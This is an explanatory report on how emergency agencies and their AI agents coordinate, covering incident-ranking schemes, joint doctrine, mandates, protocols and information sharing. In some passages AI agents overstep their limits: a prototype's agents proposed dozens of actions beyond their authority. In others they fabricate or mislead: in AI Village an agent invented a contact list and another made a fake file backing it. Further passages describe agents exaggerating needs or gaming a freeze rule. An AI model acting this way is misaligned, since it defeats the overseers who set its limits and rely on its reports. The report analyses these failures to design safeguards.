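FIRESCOPE lists five common considerations for ranking incidents. Threats to the lives of the public and responders come first. The others are threats to property and infrastructure, the complexity of the incident, environmental damage and economic damage. The group rates both the current threat and projections for the next 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours. A threat to property counts only if it could do significant harm within 48 hours, and it rates higher if the loss is more probable. Infrastructure gets the highest rating in its category if it has shut down or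 is about to.

These considerations give some guidance on the two generators in the substation example, if the group treats each request as its own incident.

| Request | Threat to life | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping station for the fire service's hydrants | High if the fire spreads while water pressure is low | Loss of nearby buildings |
| Police radio site | Grows as the batteries run down | Slower response to unrelated emergencies |
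| Underground station without lights or fans | High until the passengers are out, then low | Longer closure of the line |
| Control room of the neighboring substation | Mostly indirect | Restoring power sooner could end the need for the other generators |

All four agencies can truthfully describe their request as a matter of life and death, so putting life first doesn't settle much. The utility's claim is the least direct but may be the best argued. FIRESCOPE allows for such indirect harm, and gives the example of a storm that does little damage to a dam but causes a flood that kills people downstream.

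If the radio site's batteries will last two hours and the passengers will be out of the underground station in one, a generator could serve the station first and the radio site afterwards. FIRESCOPE's 12-hour projections would miss this option. FIRESCOPE wrote the scheme for large wildfires, but agents could update the same ratings every few minutes.

The considerations also have no fixed weights, so the group still has to decide how a ranking becomes an allocation. The executives doing the ranking may also run the agencies making the requests. Each executive then has a reason to describe their own agency's need in the most alarming terms, and so does an AI agent that writes the request for them.

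FIRESCOPE's most detailed example is an earthquake that starts fires and collapses buildings across three fire districts. The fire, police and ambulance services set up a unified area command near the damage, and dispatch centers forward all requests from the area to it. When crews discover new incidents themselves, the area command gives each one a provisional number with the date and time, and dispatchers assign the official number later. Agents that lose contact with each other could use the same method to keep working without leaving two records that nobody can match afterwards.

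### The British principles and the Manchester Arena bombing

British emergency services coordinate while each keeps its own commander, rather than putting all their crews under one operations chief. JESIP, the national program that teaches these services to work together, defines a commander in its *Introduction to the Joint Doctrine* as a person with delegated authority to make decisions for their organization in the response. The doctrine followed a coroner's recommendations after the London bombings of July 7, 2005, according to JESIP's *Doctrine Review Launched* (2026).

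The commanders are supposed to meet in one place, which can be virtual, communicate, and coordinate by agreeing on priorities and making joint decisions. JESIP's *Principles for joint working* adds two principles: a joint understanding of risk, and shared awareness of what has happened and what each service can do. Each service assesses the risks itself and then shares the result, which would expose a case where the fire agent has information about a fallen pole and the transit agent doesn't.

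Two tools support the principles. M/ETHANE is a standard first report that covers whether this is a major incident, its exact location and type, the hazards, access routes, number of casualties, and emergency services present or needed. The Joint Decision Model takes commanders through a cycle of gathering information, assessing risk, checking their powers and policies, comparing options, and acting and reviewing the result. The model gives commanders a shared order for discussing a conflict, but no rule for whose view prevails if they still disagree.

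The services in Manchester had adopted these principles before a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017. The public inquiry, chaired by John Saunders, found in 2022 that the services had largely failed to apply them. The police duty officer thought that gunmen might also be at large and activated the plan for such an attack, but didn't tell the fire and ambulance services. The officer had too many tasks, and other services struggled to reach the officer by telephone. Fire crews gathered at a station about three miles away while their commanders tried to find out whether the scene was safe. The first crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The inquiry concluded that one victim would probably have survived with better care.

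This was mostly miscoordination, since every service wanted to get help to the injured. There was some real conflict too, because a fire service also has a duty not to send its crews toward a gunman. But the fire commanders weighed that duty without information that police at the scene already had. One early meeting between commanders at the arena could have given them that information.

A simulation suggests that the police officer's overload wasn't just bad luck. Brown, Power and Conchie (2021) recorded 30 senior commanders from 11 agencies as they managed a mock firearms attack on a shopping center. CREST, a British research center for security threats, published a summary. The researchers mapped who spoke to whom and coded the transcripts for signs of coordination, such as commanders confirming that they all agreed before acting. They did this for three points in the scenario: during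 the attack, 48 hours later and three weeks later.

During the attack, most information went through the police. They were so occupied with the overall strategy that they missed important information from other agencies, and decisions were late or uncertain. Later, more agencies took part, communication was spread more widely, and the commanders made more joint decisions with less conflict.

CREST suggests spreading communication out earlier. However, it was a single simulation, and much of the improvement could be because the later stages were also less urgent. The recommendation to appoint *boundary spanners*, people whose only job is to carry information between agencies, still seems worth trying because it is cheap and addresses a problem that Manchester also had. An AI agent could do part of this job and read far more messages than an officer can. It would still need a principal that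 every agency accepted, and the agencies would need another channel in case it failed.

JESIP is revising its doctrine, and a new version is due in May 2027. The call for evidence in its *Doctrine Review* (2026) includes digital information-sharing but doesn't mention AI agents.

### What research has found about ICS

A fixed hierarchy seems poorly suited to an emergency that changes every few minutes. In a 2001 study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that a large fire department could change its structure quickly because everyone knew the rules for changing it. Officers added or removed parts of the organization as needed, and people switched roles. Decisions could pass to whoever had the right expertise, even if that person was junior. When an approach failed, the officers pulled back and reorganized around a new one. Crews could improvise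 within limits, and commanders worked hard to keep everyone's understanding of the fire consistent.

The study explains how ICS can be flexible, but it covers one organization whose members shared the same training, and coordinating several agencies is harder. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) drew on nine disasters in which federal search and rescue teams took part. They concluded that ICS works best when its users already form a community, when the tasks are routine for them, and when few new groups or improvised arrangements emerge. They doubted that the government's attempt to organize all disaster response around ICS would work as intended.

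The substation fire only partly meets these conditions. Firefighters and police officers work together every week, and putting out a fire is routine. But a blackout across a third of a city is unusual, and it involves organizations, such as a robotaxi company, that may never have attended an emergency exercise.

*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) compares the use of ICS in several crises and reaches a related conclusion. Moynihan analyzed ICS as a network with a hierarchy laid over it, because its members are formally under one command but are still separate organizations that can withhold effort or dispute who is in charge. Coordination was better where the members had worked together before and trusted each other, and worse where they contested the command's authority or the network was very diverse. Putting agencies under one command doesn't make them trust each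 other, and those that first meet at the command post have little time to build trust.

These are case studies, so it is hard to separate the effect of ICS from the size of the disaster or the skill of the people involved. Jensen and Thompson (2016) reviewed the research on ICS and described it as scant, though growing. The studies used different methods but overall suggested that the system "may be limited in its usefulness". Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, examined what was known about ICS, which organizations at every level of government already had to use.

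Scholars also disagree about what would count as evidence. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) attributes the conflicting verdicts on ICS to differences in how people define it, the scale of the disasters, and how well responders implemented it. Differences in implementation make ICS hard to test, because a supporter can blame almost any failure on people not following it properly. Supporters of JESIP could defend it the same way after Manchester. They would be partly right, since the services did not follow its principles. But if services regularly fail to follow a method under pressure, the method has a weakness.

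The research gives agencies reason to keep using ICS for familiar emergencies with familiar partners, but little reason to assume that it will coordinate a response by organizations that have never worked together. None of these studies tested ICS with AI agents.

### What AI agents could take from ICS

Common terms should carry over to AI agents most easily, and agents could apply them more strictly than people do. For example, an agent could list a generator as available only after confirming that there is fuel for it and a truck to move it.

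Written objectives also help when an agent loses its connection, because approved objectives with times attached give it a record of what its principal and the other agencies last agreed. The transit agent would know that it had until 6:40 p.m. to clear the tunnel and that the utility would cut the feeder at 6:45. This is safe only if the plan also covers what happens if the train is late and nobody can report it.

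Clearly stated authority matters at least as much. A human member of unified command has known powers to commit crews and money, and what an agent can promise should be stated just as clearly. Otherwise the fire agent could accept an offer from the transit agent that the transit operator later refuses to honor. The simplest arrangement is probably for people to hold the seats in unified command and for agents to work under them in the sections, preparing plans and carrying them out. Those people would need to approve in advance any decisions that can't wait for a meeting.

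The limit of seven on a supervisor's span of control needs rethinking. It exists because a supervisor has limited attention, and an agent could coordinate many more units. But the people agents turn to for help, such as Waymo's remote assistants, still have limited attention. A city should therefore count how many agents could ask the same official for a decision at once, as well as how many normally do.

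It is less clear what would replace the trust that people build by training together. After several exercises, a fire chief has a sense of which police commanders will keep their promises. An agent can take part in exercises too, and could run thousands of simulated ones overnight, which would give the other agencies a much longer record than they have for any person. But that record applies to a particular version of the software, and the agencies may still be relying on it after the supplier has replaced the underlying model.

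People also repair failures informally. San Francisco's mayor once got results from Waymo by text message after its hotline had failed. Bigley and Roberts describe a similar practice in the fire department, where a junior person with the right knowledge could take over a decision. An agent that accepted only messages in the approved format from the approved sender would have ignored the mayor. But an agent that accepted instructions from anyone who sounded important would be easy to deceive, and one that took over decisions because it judged itself the expert would be freelancing. To keep this kind of repair, agencies have to decide in advance who may interrupt an agent outside the normal channels, what that person may order it to do, and how the agent can check who is calling.

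## Setting each agent's mandate and the rules between agents

Before a crisis, an agency needs to put in writing its own agent's mandate and the rules between its agent and other agencies' agents. It can write the mandate alone, but it has to negotiate the rules with the other agencies. Both need to be good, because neither makes up for flaws in the other.

### A mandate for the transit agent

In the substation example, an experienced transit controller knows roughly what the operator's mandate requires in an emergency. An agent has to be told what to achieve, which duties it may never trade away, what it may give up to other agencies, and which decisions belong to a person. The entries below are invented, and a real operator would take the duties from its safety rules and its lawyers.

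| Part of the mandate | Entry for the transit agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | Get all passengers out of the tunnel and the dark station as early as possible. After that, restore as much safe service as possible. |
| Duties it may not trade | Never send a train toward people on the track. Never report the tunnel as empty before staff have checked it. Tell the fire service at once about trapped or injured passengers. |
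| What it may concede | Send buses by the detour if this adds no more than 15 minutes. Give up a generator once the station is empty. Accept a power cut on the feeder if the last train has time to reach a platform. |
| What needs approval | Letting passengers walk out through the tunnel. Accepting a power cut while a train is between stations. |

Combining the first two rows into a single score could lead the agent to accept a serious injury in exchange for shorter waits. Suppose it loses one point for every minute a passenger waits and 10,000 points for a serious injury. Saving 2,000 passengers a six-minute wait is then worth 12,000 points, so the agent would accept an injury to achieve it. With a separate list of duties, the agent first discards every plan that breaches a duty and then uses the objective to choose among the rest. The agent must be able to meet these duties, because one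 such as "Expose nobody to any risk" would rule out every plan, including doing nothing.

Duties can also conflict across agencies. Suppose the fire agent may never delay a rescue or send crews near a live line, and the transit agent may never accept a power cut with a train in the tunnel. If someone is trapped in the burning building while a train is still moving through the tunnel, no joint plan satisfies all three duties. Agencies can find such conflicts months before a crisis by comparing their lists of duties, and then decide which duty takes priority or who will choose. The table therefore requires approval for a power cut with a train between stations instead of banning it outright.

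### Enforcing the limits from outside the agent

An agent might ignore limits that exist only in its instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the limits in a separate file, called a *behavioral envelope*. It specifies which tools, data and other agents each agent may use, how much discretion it has, what it may spend, whether it may create subordinate agents, and which actions need a person's approval. Software between the agent and its tools checks each proposed action and can allow it, block it, alter it (for example by removing confidential details) or pause it for a person to review. The agents can't widen their own limits, because any change to the envelope needs separate authorization.

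In one example, each agency responding to a disaster governs its own agents. The lead agency's agents can dispatch standard equipment on their own, but an evacuation order goes to the human incident commander, who approves it and adds a block to it.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran this emergency scenario 50 times, using agents powered by a small language model. In the 25 ordinary runs, the agents proposed seven actions beyond their authority. In the other 25, every agent could see every tool, including those it had no right to use, and the agents proposed 45 such actions. The software refused all of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't present this as a security evaluation, and a script approved every request for human review. But the counts suggest that agents will try to use tools they can see, so the limits should be set somewhere the agents can't alter.

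A check of this kind can block a forbidden action, such as reporting that the tunnel is empty when no staff member has confirmed it, but it can't make an agent act. If an agent neglects its duty to tell the fire service about trapped passengers, there is no proposed action to block. The operator needs a different safeguard for that duty, such as an alarm that sounds when a report of trapped passengers isn't followed by a matching message to the fire service within 30 seconds.

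### What the operator meant and what the agent does

Reid and colleagues use the term *specification-execution gap* for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. The gap exists because an agent has to reason about situations the principal didn't foresee.

For example, the transit agent's objective is to get all passengers out of the tunnel, but its data may track only trains. It could treat the tunnel as empty once the last train reaches a platform, even if 40 people have left a stalled train and are still walking along the track.

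Forms with required fields can reduce this problem. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent in plain prose, without the departure city or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask. A "tunnel clear" message could require the number of trains remaining, the number of people on foot, and the name of the person who checked.

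Forms don't help if two organizations use the same word differently. Operators in a utility's control room may use "off" to mean that a switch is open. Before a fire crew brings water near the line, it needs to know that the line is dead and that nobody can switch it back on by mistake. The crew could misread a correctly formatted "feeder status: off" as confirming both. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the agencies' agreement define important terms as well as the message format.

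Interpretations can also drift as agents adapt to one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies share a digital workspace. One model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, when asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents that found the file took it as proof the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Today's models are much more capable, but agencies that share a common operating picture should still label each entry with its creator and supporting evidence.

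### Faithful agents can still cooperate badly

Even if the transit operator and every other agency close this gap completely, their agents can still jam the corridor. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) explain why by separating two kinds of loss: *control* problems, where an agent serves its own principal badly, and *cooperation* problems, where agents work together badly even if each serves its principal well.

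A *delegation game* has two payoff tables for the same set of actions. One contains the scores the agents pursue, and the other what their principals get. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Definition | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, after rescaling both so that only the preferences count | The preferences are identical (0 means they are opposite). |
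| Individual capability | How far the agent gets from its worst possible score toward its best, given what the others do | The agent always makes its best response. |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the interests of the whole group, with more weight on agents that have more at stake | All the agents want the same thing. |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best possible outcome the agents close together | The agents reach the highest possible total. |

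An outcome is stable, or an *equilibrium*, if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The table's definition of collective capability applies to agents with perfect individual capability. Sourbut and colleagues lower the starting point for agents that make mistakes.

In the corridor game from the first section, an agent gets 3 for the corridor, 1 for the slow detour and 0 in a jam. Two faithful but equally stubborn agents average 0.75 each, compared with 2 each if they agree to toss a coin. Their collective capability is 0 without the coin toss and 1 with it. The lost 1.25 is a pure cooperation loss, because making either agent more faithful would recover none of it.

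Now suppose that the stranded passengers are waiting along the detour. The transit operator would get 3 from sending its buses that way and only 1 from the corridor, but it told its agent to minimize driving time, so the agent has the two scores reversed. The agents follow the coin toss, and by their own scores they can't do better. Both agencies actually get 3 when the fire service wins the toss and 1 when transit wins, for an average of 2. They could have had 3 every time, because they never had a conflict. The transit operator has to correct the mandate it gave its agent to recover the lost point, since a better protocol between the agents can't recover it.

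Sourbut and colleagues prove that this independence is general: fixing the values of any three measures does not restrict the value of the fourth. They also construct games in which every agent is perfectly faithful and competent, yet the principals get close to the worst possible result. This can happen even when the agents' aims are nearly identical.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' total loss. In simplified form, it is

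loss ≤ misalignment with principals + individual mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × (best outcome − worst stable outcome) + a correction for mismatched scales.

Agents that maximize a total score need to score outcomes on a common scale. Suppose the fire agent scores its outcomes out of 10 and the transit agent scores its outcomes out of 1,000. Maximizing the total will nearly always favor transit, even though each agent ranks outcomes exactly as its principal does. No agency could then gain without another losing, but the result may be very far from what the agencies would consider fair. To set a common scale, the agencies have to agree on how many minutes of passenger delay equal a given danger to a fire crew. This is a political decision, and the calculation needs it as an input.

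In experiments on small, randomly generated games, principals did better as each of the measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The games didn't model emergencies, so this ranking shouldn't decide how a city spends its money. The model also assumes that only agents act, whereas in a real fire, officers and drivers would act too. The model can still help diagnose why a joint exercise went badly. Each agency can first check whether its own agent pursued what the agency wanted. If all the agents did, the fault probably lies in the rules between them.

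### One command, a federation or no agreement

Somebody has to write those rules and settle disputes under them. The agencies could put one body in command, sign a shared agreement, or let their agents deal with each other as peers without an agreement.

Debnath, Shafran and Waichman (2026), in *Wildfires Don't Just Need Better Prediction*, argue for setting up a top-down structure with objectives for the whole system before adding AI agents at the local, regional and state or federal levels. When several wildfires burn at once, a local commander has reason to ask for more engines than the fire needs, because other districts bear much of the cost of sending them. Rules for reimbursing mutual aid can make this worse. Each district becomes better prepared while the region as a whole becomes less prepared. Debnath and colleagues see this as a governance problem that technology can't solve by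 itself. Under their proposal, a shared reward would train all the agents to minimize total damage and deployment costs.

They are right about the incentive, and a hierarchy can also settle a dispute quickly. But their proposal is a conceptual framework, and it suits wildfires better than a city blackout. Fire districts do the same job, so they mean roughly the same thing by "total damage", whereas a police force and an electricity utility don't. A city may also have no legal power to put a utility under its command.

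A shared reward also gets agents to agree by making them less faithful to their own principals. A transit agent trained to minimize the city's total damage might accept a power cut that strands its own train, and the transit operator would still have to answer to the passengers. The body at the top also depends on what the agencies report, so an agency can still gain by exaggerating unless somebody checks its reports.

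In a federation, each agency keeps its own duties and authority, as in unified command. Reid and colleagues divide the arrangement into an agreement and the infrastructure to carry it out. The agreement covers how members configure their agents, how they resolve disputes and who is liable for harm. The infrastructure includes message formats, a way to identify each agent, and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

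Agreements take a long time to negotiate, and the signatories may avoid the hardest questions. A clause that requires the parties to "consult" is useless when a train is four minutes from the platform. Members also can't inspect each other's agents. Once an agent makes a commitment to another organization, its principal can't undo it alone, and Reid and colleagues point out that the remedies move only as fast as people or legal processes do. That is a good reason to require approval for such commitments when the consequences are serious.

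An outside body could make a federation easier to set up by leaving each city less to work out for itself. RAND's *Tech Can Avert Catastrophic Fires. What’s Missing Is Coordination* (2026) proposes a neutral federal entity for wildfire technology that would connect fire agencies, utilities and others, set standards so that their systems work together, and help with testing and procurement. The local agreement would still have to cover who gets to use a road during a fire, because the entity would not decide that.

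Peers without an agreement can start immediately and work with whoever arrives, such as a repair crew from another state's utility. However, Reid and colleagues expect such agents to distrust each other by default and to contain and verify every interaction, which takes time they may not have in an emergency.

A city can't avoid this situation entirely, because some agents on its streets will belong to companies that never signed an agreement. Laws such as California's geofencing directives can still bind those companies.

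A federation is the most realistic base for the substation city, but its agreement should name one decision-maker for each resource where delay is dangerous. Putting a resource under one authority is much easier than putting an entire agency under one. The regional pool already controls the two generators, so it can rank the four requests by a single standard, much as Debnath and colleagues recommend. The agreement should also name a person or body to make decisions about the feeder, even though the utility, the fire service and the transit operator will never share one commander.

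### MPAC on the road corridor

MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for agents with different principals, turns such rules into 21 types of message. A program called the coordinator receives the messages and puts them in a single order. It detects overlapping plans and checks who has authority to settle a dispute. On the road corridor, it would work like this:

1. **Join.** The fire and transit agents each send a `HELLO` message with their credentials and the roles they want. The coordinator replies with the rules of the session and the roles it grants. An agent can't make itself the arbiter by asking.
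2. **Announce intent.** The fire agent sends `INTENT_ANNOUNCE`, which states its objective, its priority, the road it will use and how long the plan stays valid. The transit agent does the same for its buses.
3. **Detect overlap.** The coordinator compares the resources in the two plans and finds the corridor in both.
4. **Report conflict.** It sends `CONFLICT_REPORT` with the type of conflict, its severity and the agents involved. Each agent answers with `CONFLICT_ACK`, which marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed. Here, both dispute it and give their reasons.
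5. **Escalate.** One of them sends `CONFLICT_ESCALATE` to the arbiter that the agencies chose beforehand.
6. **Resolve.** The arbiter sends `RESOLUTION`, giving the fire engines the corridor for eight minutes and the buses the corridor after that. The message records who decided and what information the decision was based on. The coordinator would reject the same message from an agent without the authority to send it.

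A setting determines whether an agent needs authorization before it acts. In *pre-commit* mode, the fire agent proposes the movement, waits for authorization, sends the engines and reports that they have gone. In *post-commit* mode, an agent acts first and reports afterwards. Qian and colleagues recommend pre-commit for work across organizations, but the software defaults to post-commit, according to its PyPI download page, *mpac-protocol*. A city that kept this default could learn about a conflict only when the vehicles were already facing each other. The software also asks for no credentials by default.

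The coordinator finds only the overlaps that agents declare. If one agent writes "Harbor Avenue" and another writes "bus route 12", the coordinator may not recognize them as the same road. A conflict over the feeder is harder to detect because the utility's plan names a power line and transit's plan names a tunnel. The coordinator will miss it unless the transit agent also lists the line that powers its trains. So before a crisis, the agencies need a shared list of resources and what depends on each.

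### The evidence for MPAC

Qian and colleagues tested the protocol's speed by having three AI agents review a software change that affected three connected modules. They ran the task once the traditional way, with the agents working one after another and a human passing information between them, and once with the agents working in parallel using MPAC.

| Time in seconds | Traditional | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
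| Coordination overhead (waiting for others or redoing work) | 68.65 | 3.02 |
| Decision time, added up across the agents | 63.11 | 57.13 |
| Total time from start to finish | 131.76 | 27.38 |

Decision time barely changed, so the agents saved time by waiting less. But three agents working at once would usually finish sooner than three taking turns, with or without MPAC. A fairer baseline would be agents that work in parallel and coordinate through an ordinary group chat. Emergency dispatchers don't work strictly one after another, so a city shouldn't expect a similar gain.

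Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single run. The reviewers also all wanted the software to work, so the test provides little evidence about agents whose principals want different things. In another demonstration, two agents with overlapping plans both concluded that an urgent security fix should go before a routine cleanup. The fire and transit agents would find it much harder to agree on whose job is routine.

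The stronger evidence is that the rules hold in software. Qian and colleagues wrote 66 tests that try to get around them, for example by sending a resolution without authority. The current version still has two gaps that matter in an emergency. It relies on a single coordinator, which could fail in the same blackout as everything else, and it only partly handles participants that lie.

### The danger of freezing a disputed resource

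If nobody settles a conflict in time, MPAC freezes the disputed resource, and the coordinator rejects new changes to it. This is sensible for a computer file, which will be the same in an hour, but a fire will keep changing during the freeze.

If the coordinator freezes the corridor, neither the fire engines nor the buses are authorized to use it. Both agents may then turn to the detour and start the same dispute there. The freeze avoids a collision in the corridor but helps neither agency, because the road stays empty while people wait at both ends.

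Freezing a disputed switch always favors the party that prefers things as they are, even though it looks neutral. Freezing the feeder keeps the line live, so the transit agent can win by disputing every proposal until the time runs out. An agent faithful to its mandate might well discover this tactic. If a switch is already off, the same rule favors whoever wants it off.

The default time limits are also too long. PyPI lists 300 seconds before an unresolved conflict times out and 90 seconds before the coordinator treats a silent agent as unavailable. The last train would reach the platform in four minutes, a minute before the conflict would time out. Agencies can shorten these limits, but then the freeze would just happen sooner.

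The same problem occurs more widely when the coordinator fails, because MPAC then forbids agents to change any shared resource until the coordinator recovers. This prevents conflicting edits in software, but in a fire, an agent that obeyed the rule would stop sending engines down shared roads during the outage.

Agencies that adopt MPAC should replace the freeze with a default action for each resource. For the corridor, the rule might be that fire engines go first if nobody has decided within 20 seconds. The right rule for the feeder is less obvious because someone could die either way, but the agencies can at least choose it deliberately rather than keep a default from a code-editing tool.

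### What the common protocols leave out

MPAC is still an experimental draft, and suppliers are more likely to offer agents that support a better-known protocol. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines five of these as they stood in June 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. The other three handle structured messages (ACP), routing between networks (ANP), and public records of identity and reputation (ERC-8004).

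They checked each specification for six things that a group of agents needs in order to make decisions together.

| Need | Found in the five protocols |
|---|---|
| Membership: who may join, and in what role | Partly in A2A, ACP and ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation: making and challenging arguments | Partly in ACP |
| Voting | None |
| Keeping a record of minority views | None |
| Escalation to a human authority | None |
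| A tamper-evident record for reconstructing decisions | Partly in MCP and ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully met any of the six needs. The highest score was 2 out of 12, with two points given for full support and one for partial support. Kang and Diponegoro noted that developers could add the missing functions to A2A as extensions, but found that nobody had. They expected the gap to narrow considerably within six to twelve months, so an agency buying a system now should check the protocols' current versions.

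The analysis covers only what the specifications contain. A supplier can build voting or escalation on top of any of these protocols, but two suppliers' versions may not work together. The six needs aren't equally important in an emergency. Voting would be a poor way to decide about the feeder, because three agencies could outvote the one whose crews or passengers are in danger. MPAC has no voting message either, and a city could probably do without one.

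The lack of escalation is much more serious. A2A lets a fire agent ask a utility's agent to open a switch, but it has no standard way to specify when the request must go to a person instead, or which person. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted protocol for pausing an agent, showing a reviewer what is at stake, recording the decision and resuming. Agencies therefore have to write these steps into their own agreement and require every supplier to implement them in the same way.

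## Sharing information when an agency gains by hiding or exaggerating

Even good rules between agents fail if the agents apply them to wrong or missing facts. In the substation fire, a common operating picture would have to cover which streets are open, which lines are live, where the crews are, how many people are trapped, how long each battery will last, and what each agency needs next. Each agency has only part of this information. Flynn-Nevins, the emergency management official, told Daftari that organizations often work in silos, which prevents anyone from getting a complete picture of an incident.

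Agencies can have understandable reasons to withhold information. The platform in Daftari's article would let residents register their medical and mobility needs before a disaster. Rescue crews could use that list, but privacy law may stop the fire service from passing it to a bus operator. The police may not want to reveal a radio site's location. A company such as Waymo may treat its failures as commercial secrets. Any agency may worry that a shared log will later show who was at fault.

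Organizations sometimes overestimate the legal barriers to sharing information. American electric utilities and gas pipelines worried that federal conduct rules barred them from discussing their operations with each other. After conferences in 2012, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 787, which expressly lets utilities and interstate pipelines share nonpublic operational information to keep service reliable. A "no conduit" rule forbids recipients to pass it to outsiders or to their own marketing staff. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, recounts the order's history. City agencies could write a similar permission that names the data, the purpose and who may see it.

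Agencies that are free to share information can still misunderstand the situation because nobody asks for a fact, two organizations use the same word for different things, or an agency exaggerates.

### The Texas blackout of February 2021

In February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to gas facilities that fueled the state's power plants. During a severe freeze, plants were failing faster than ERCOT, the grid operator, could replace their output, so it ordered utilities to disconnect customers. At one point its operators had nine minutes to keep about 17,000 megawatts of generation from shutting down, a loss that could have blacked out the whole grid. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. According to FERC and NERC, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

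Utilities try to spare critical customers when they cut power, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed weren't protected. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) explains why. A gas company had to fill out a form to get on its utility's critical list, and major companies told legislators they hadn't known the form existed. Some companies read "critical" narrowly and assumed they didn't qualify. Other facilities became critical only when the rest froze. Oncor, a large utility, went into the storm with 35 gas facilities on its list and added 168 by the end of the week. A later news account, *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*, reports that Oncor's network actually had 795.

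Nobody gained from this, because the gas companies wanted power and the utilities wanted the power plants to have gas. ERCOT didn't foresee the effect because the utilities choose which customers to disconnect. A few days before the storm, more than 100 gas and power executives, regulators and ERCOT engineers held a conference call about keeping the gas system running, but they talked mainly about heating homes.

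The missing forms made the blackout worse but didn't cause it. FERC and NERC attribute either 23.5 or 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production to lost power, depending on the passage. Both figures include outages caused by the weather, and nobody knows how much the deliberate cuts contributed. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58 percent of the fall. Problems with the gas supply explain only 27.3 percent of the power plant failures across the affected region, so the head of an industry council seems to have been too optimistic in telling legislators that Texas would have had only "minor disruptions" if the gas had kept flowing.

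Asking worked where companies tried it. In a neighboring grid region, two companies contacted gas operators during the storm and either left them connected or confirmed that they had their own generators. Another company cut power to some wells and received no inquiries or concerns, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the cuts did no harm.

A Texas law from June 2021 relies less on customers coming forward. It created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, identify the critical sites and update the map every year. Agencies in the substation city could build a similar map, and the utility's agent could check it before opening any switch.

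### Whether groups of AI agents ask

No map is complete, so agents also have to find out what the others know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with *hidden-profile* tasks, which psychologists devised for human groups. Every member gets the same basic facts, which point to a wrong answer. Each member also gets a fact the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining these unshared facts. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

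In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or to North Hill. All of them know that West City and East Town are ready to take people in and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the remaining option is to take the driveway to North Hill.

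Li and colleagues collected 65 such tasks in a benchmark called HiddenBench and ran each one ten times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent in a group and 98.1 percent with all the facts.

Longer discussion didn't solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose to 23.3 percent after 15 rounds, then fell to 13.3 percent after 20. Instructing the agents to share everything they knew raised the score to only 46.7 percent. In a test on 18 tasks, changing the procedure helped much more.

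| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents reasoned well about facts once they had them, but often failed to share them. Under "exchange, then decide", agents spend two rounds each sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. A city could adopt this at almost no cost, but should expect a smaller gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent on the full benchmark without help, so these 18 tasks left unusual room for improvement.

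Appointing one agent as devil's advocate is riskier. In four-agent groups, doing so raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. But neither a model's size nor its skill at reasoning on its own reliably predicted how well it did in a group, so agencies should test the particular agents they plan to combine. Human groups in the study had the same weakness, reaching 38.5 percent after discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on controlling how agents communicate, cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared facts much more than facts only one member had.

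*BASIS* (2026) reuses the 65 tasks and adds an instruction that agencies could borrow. Under this instruction, each agent should consider what the others may know or lack and why they might be recommending something, but should not treat disagreement as deception. The last part is good advice when agents disagree because they have different information, such as when the fire agent's map shows a fallen pole and the transit agent's map doesn't.

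### One word with two meanings

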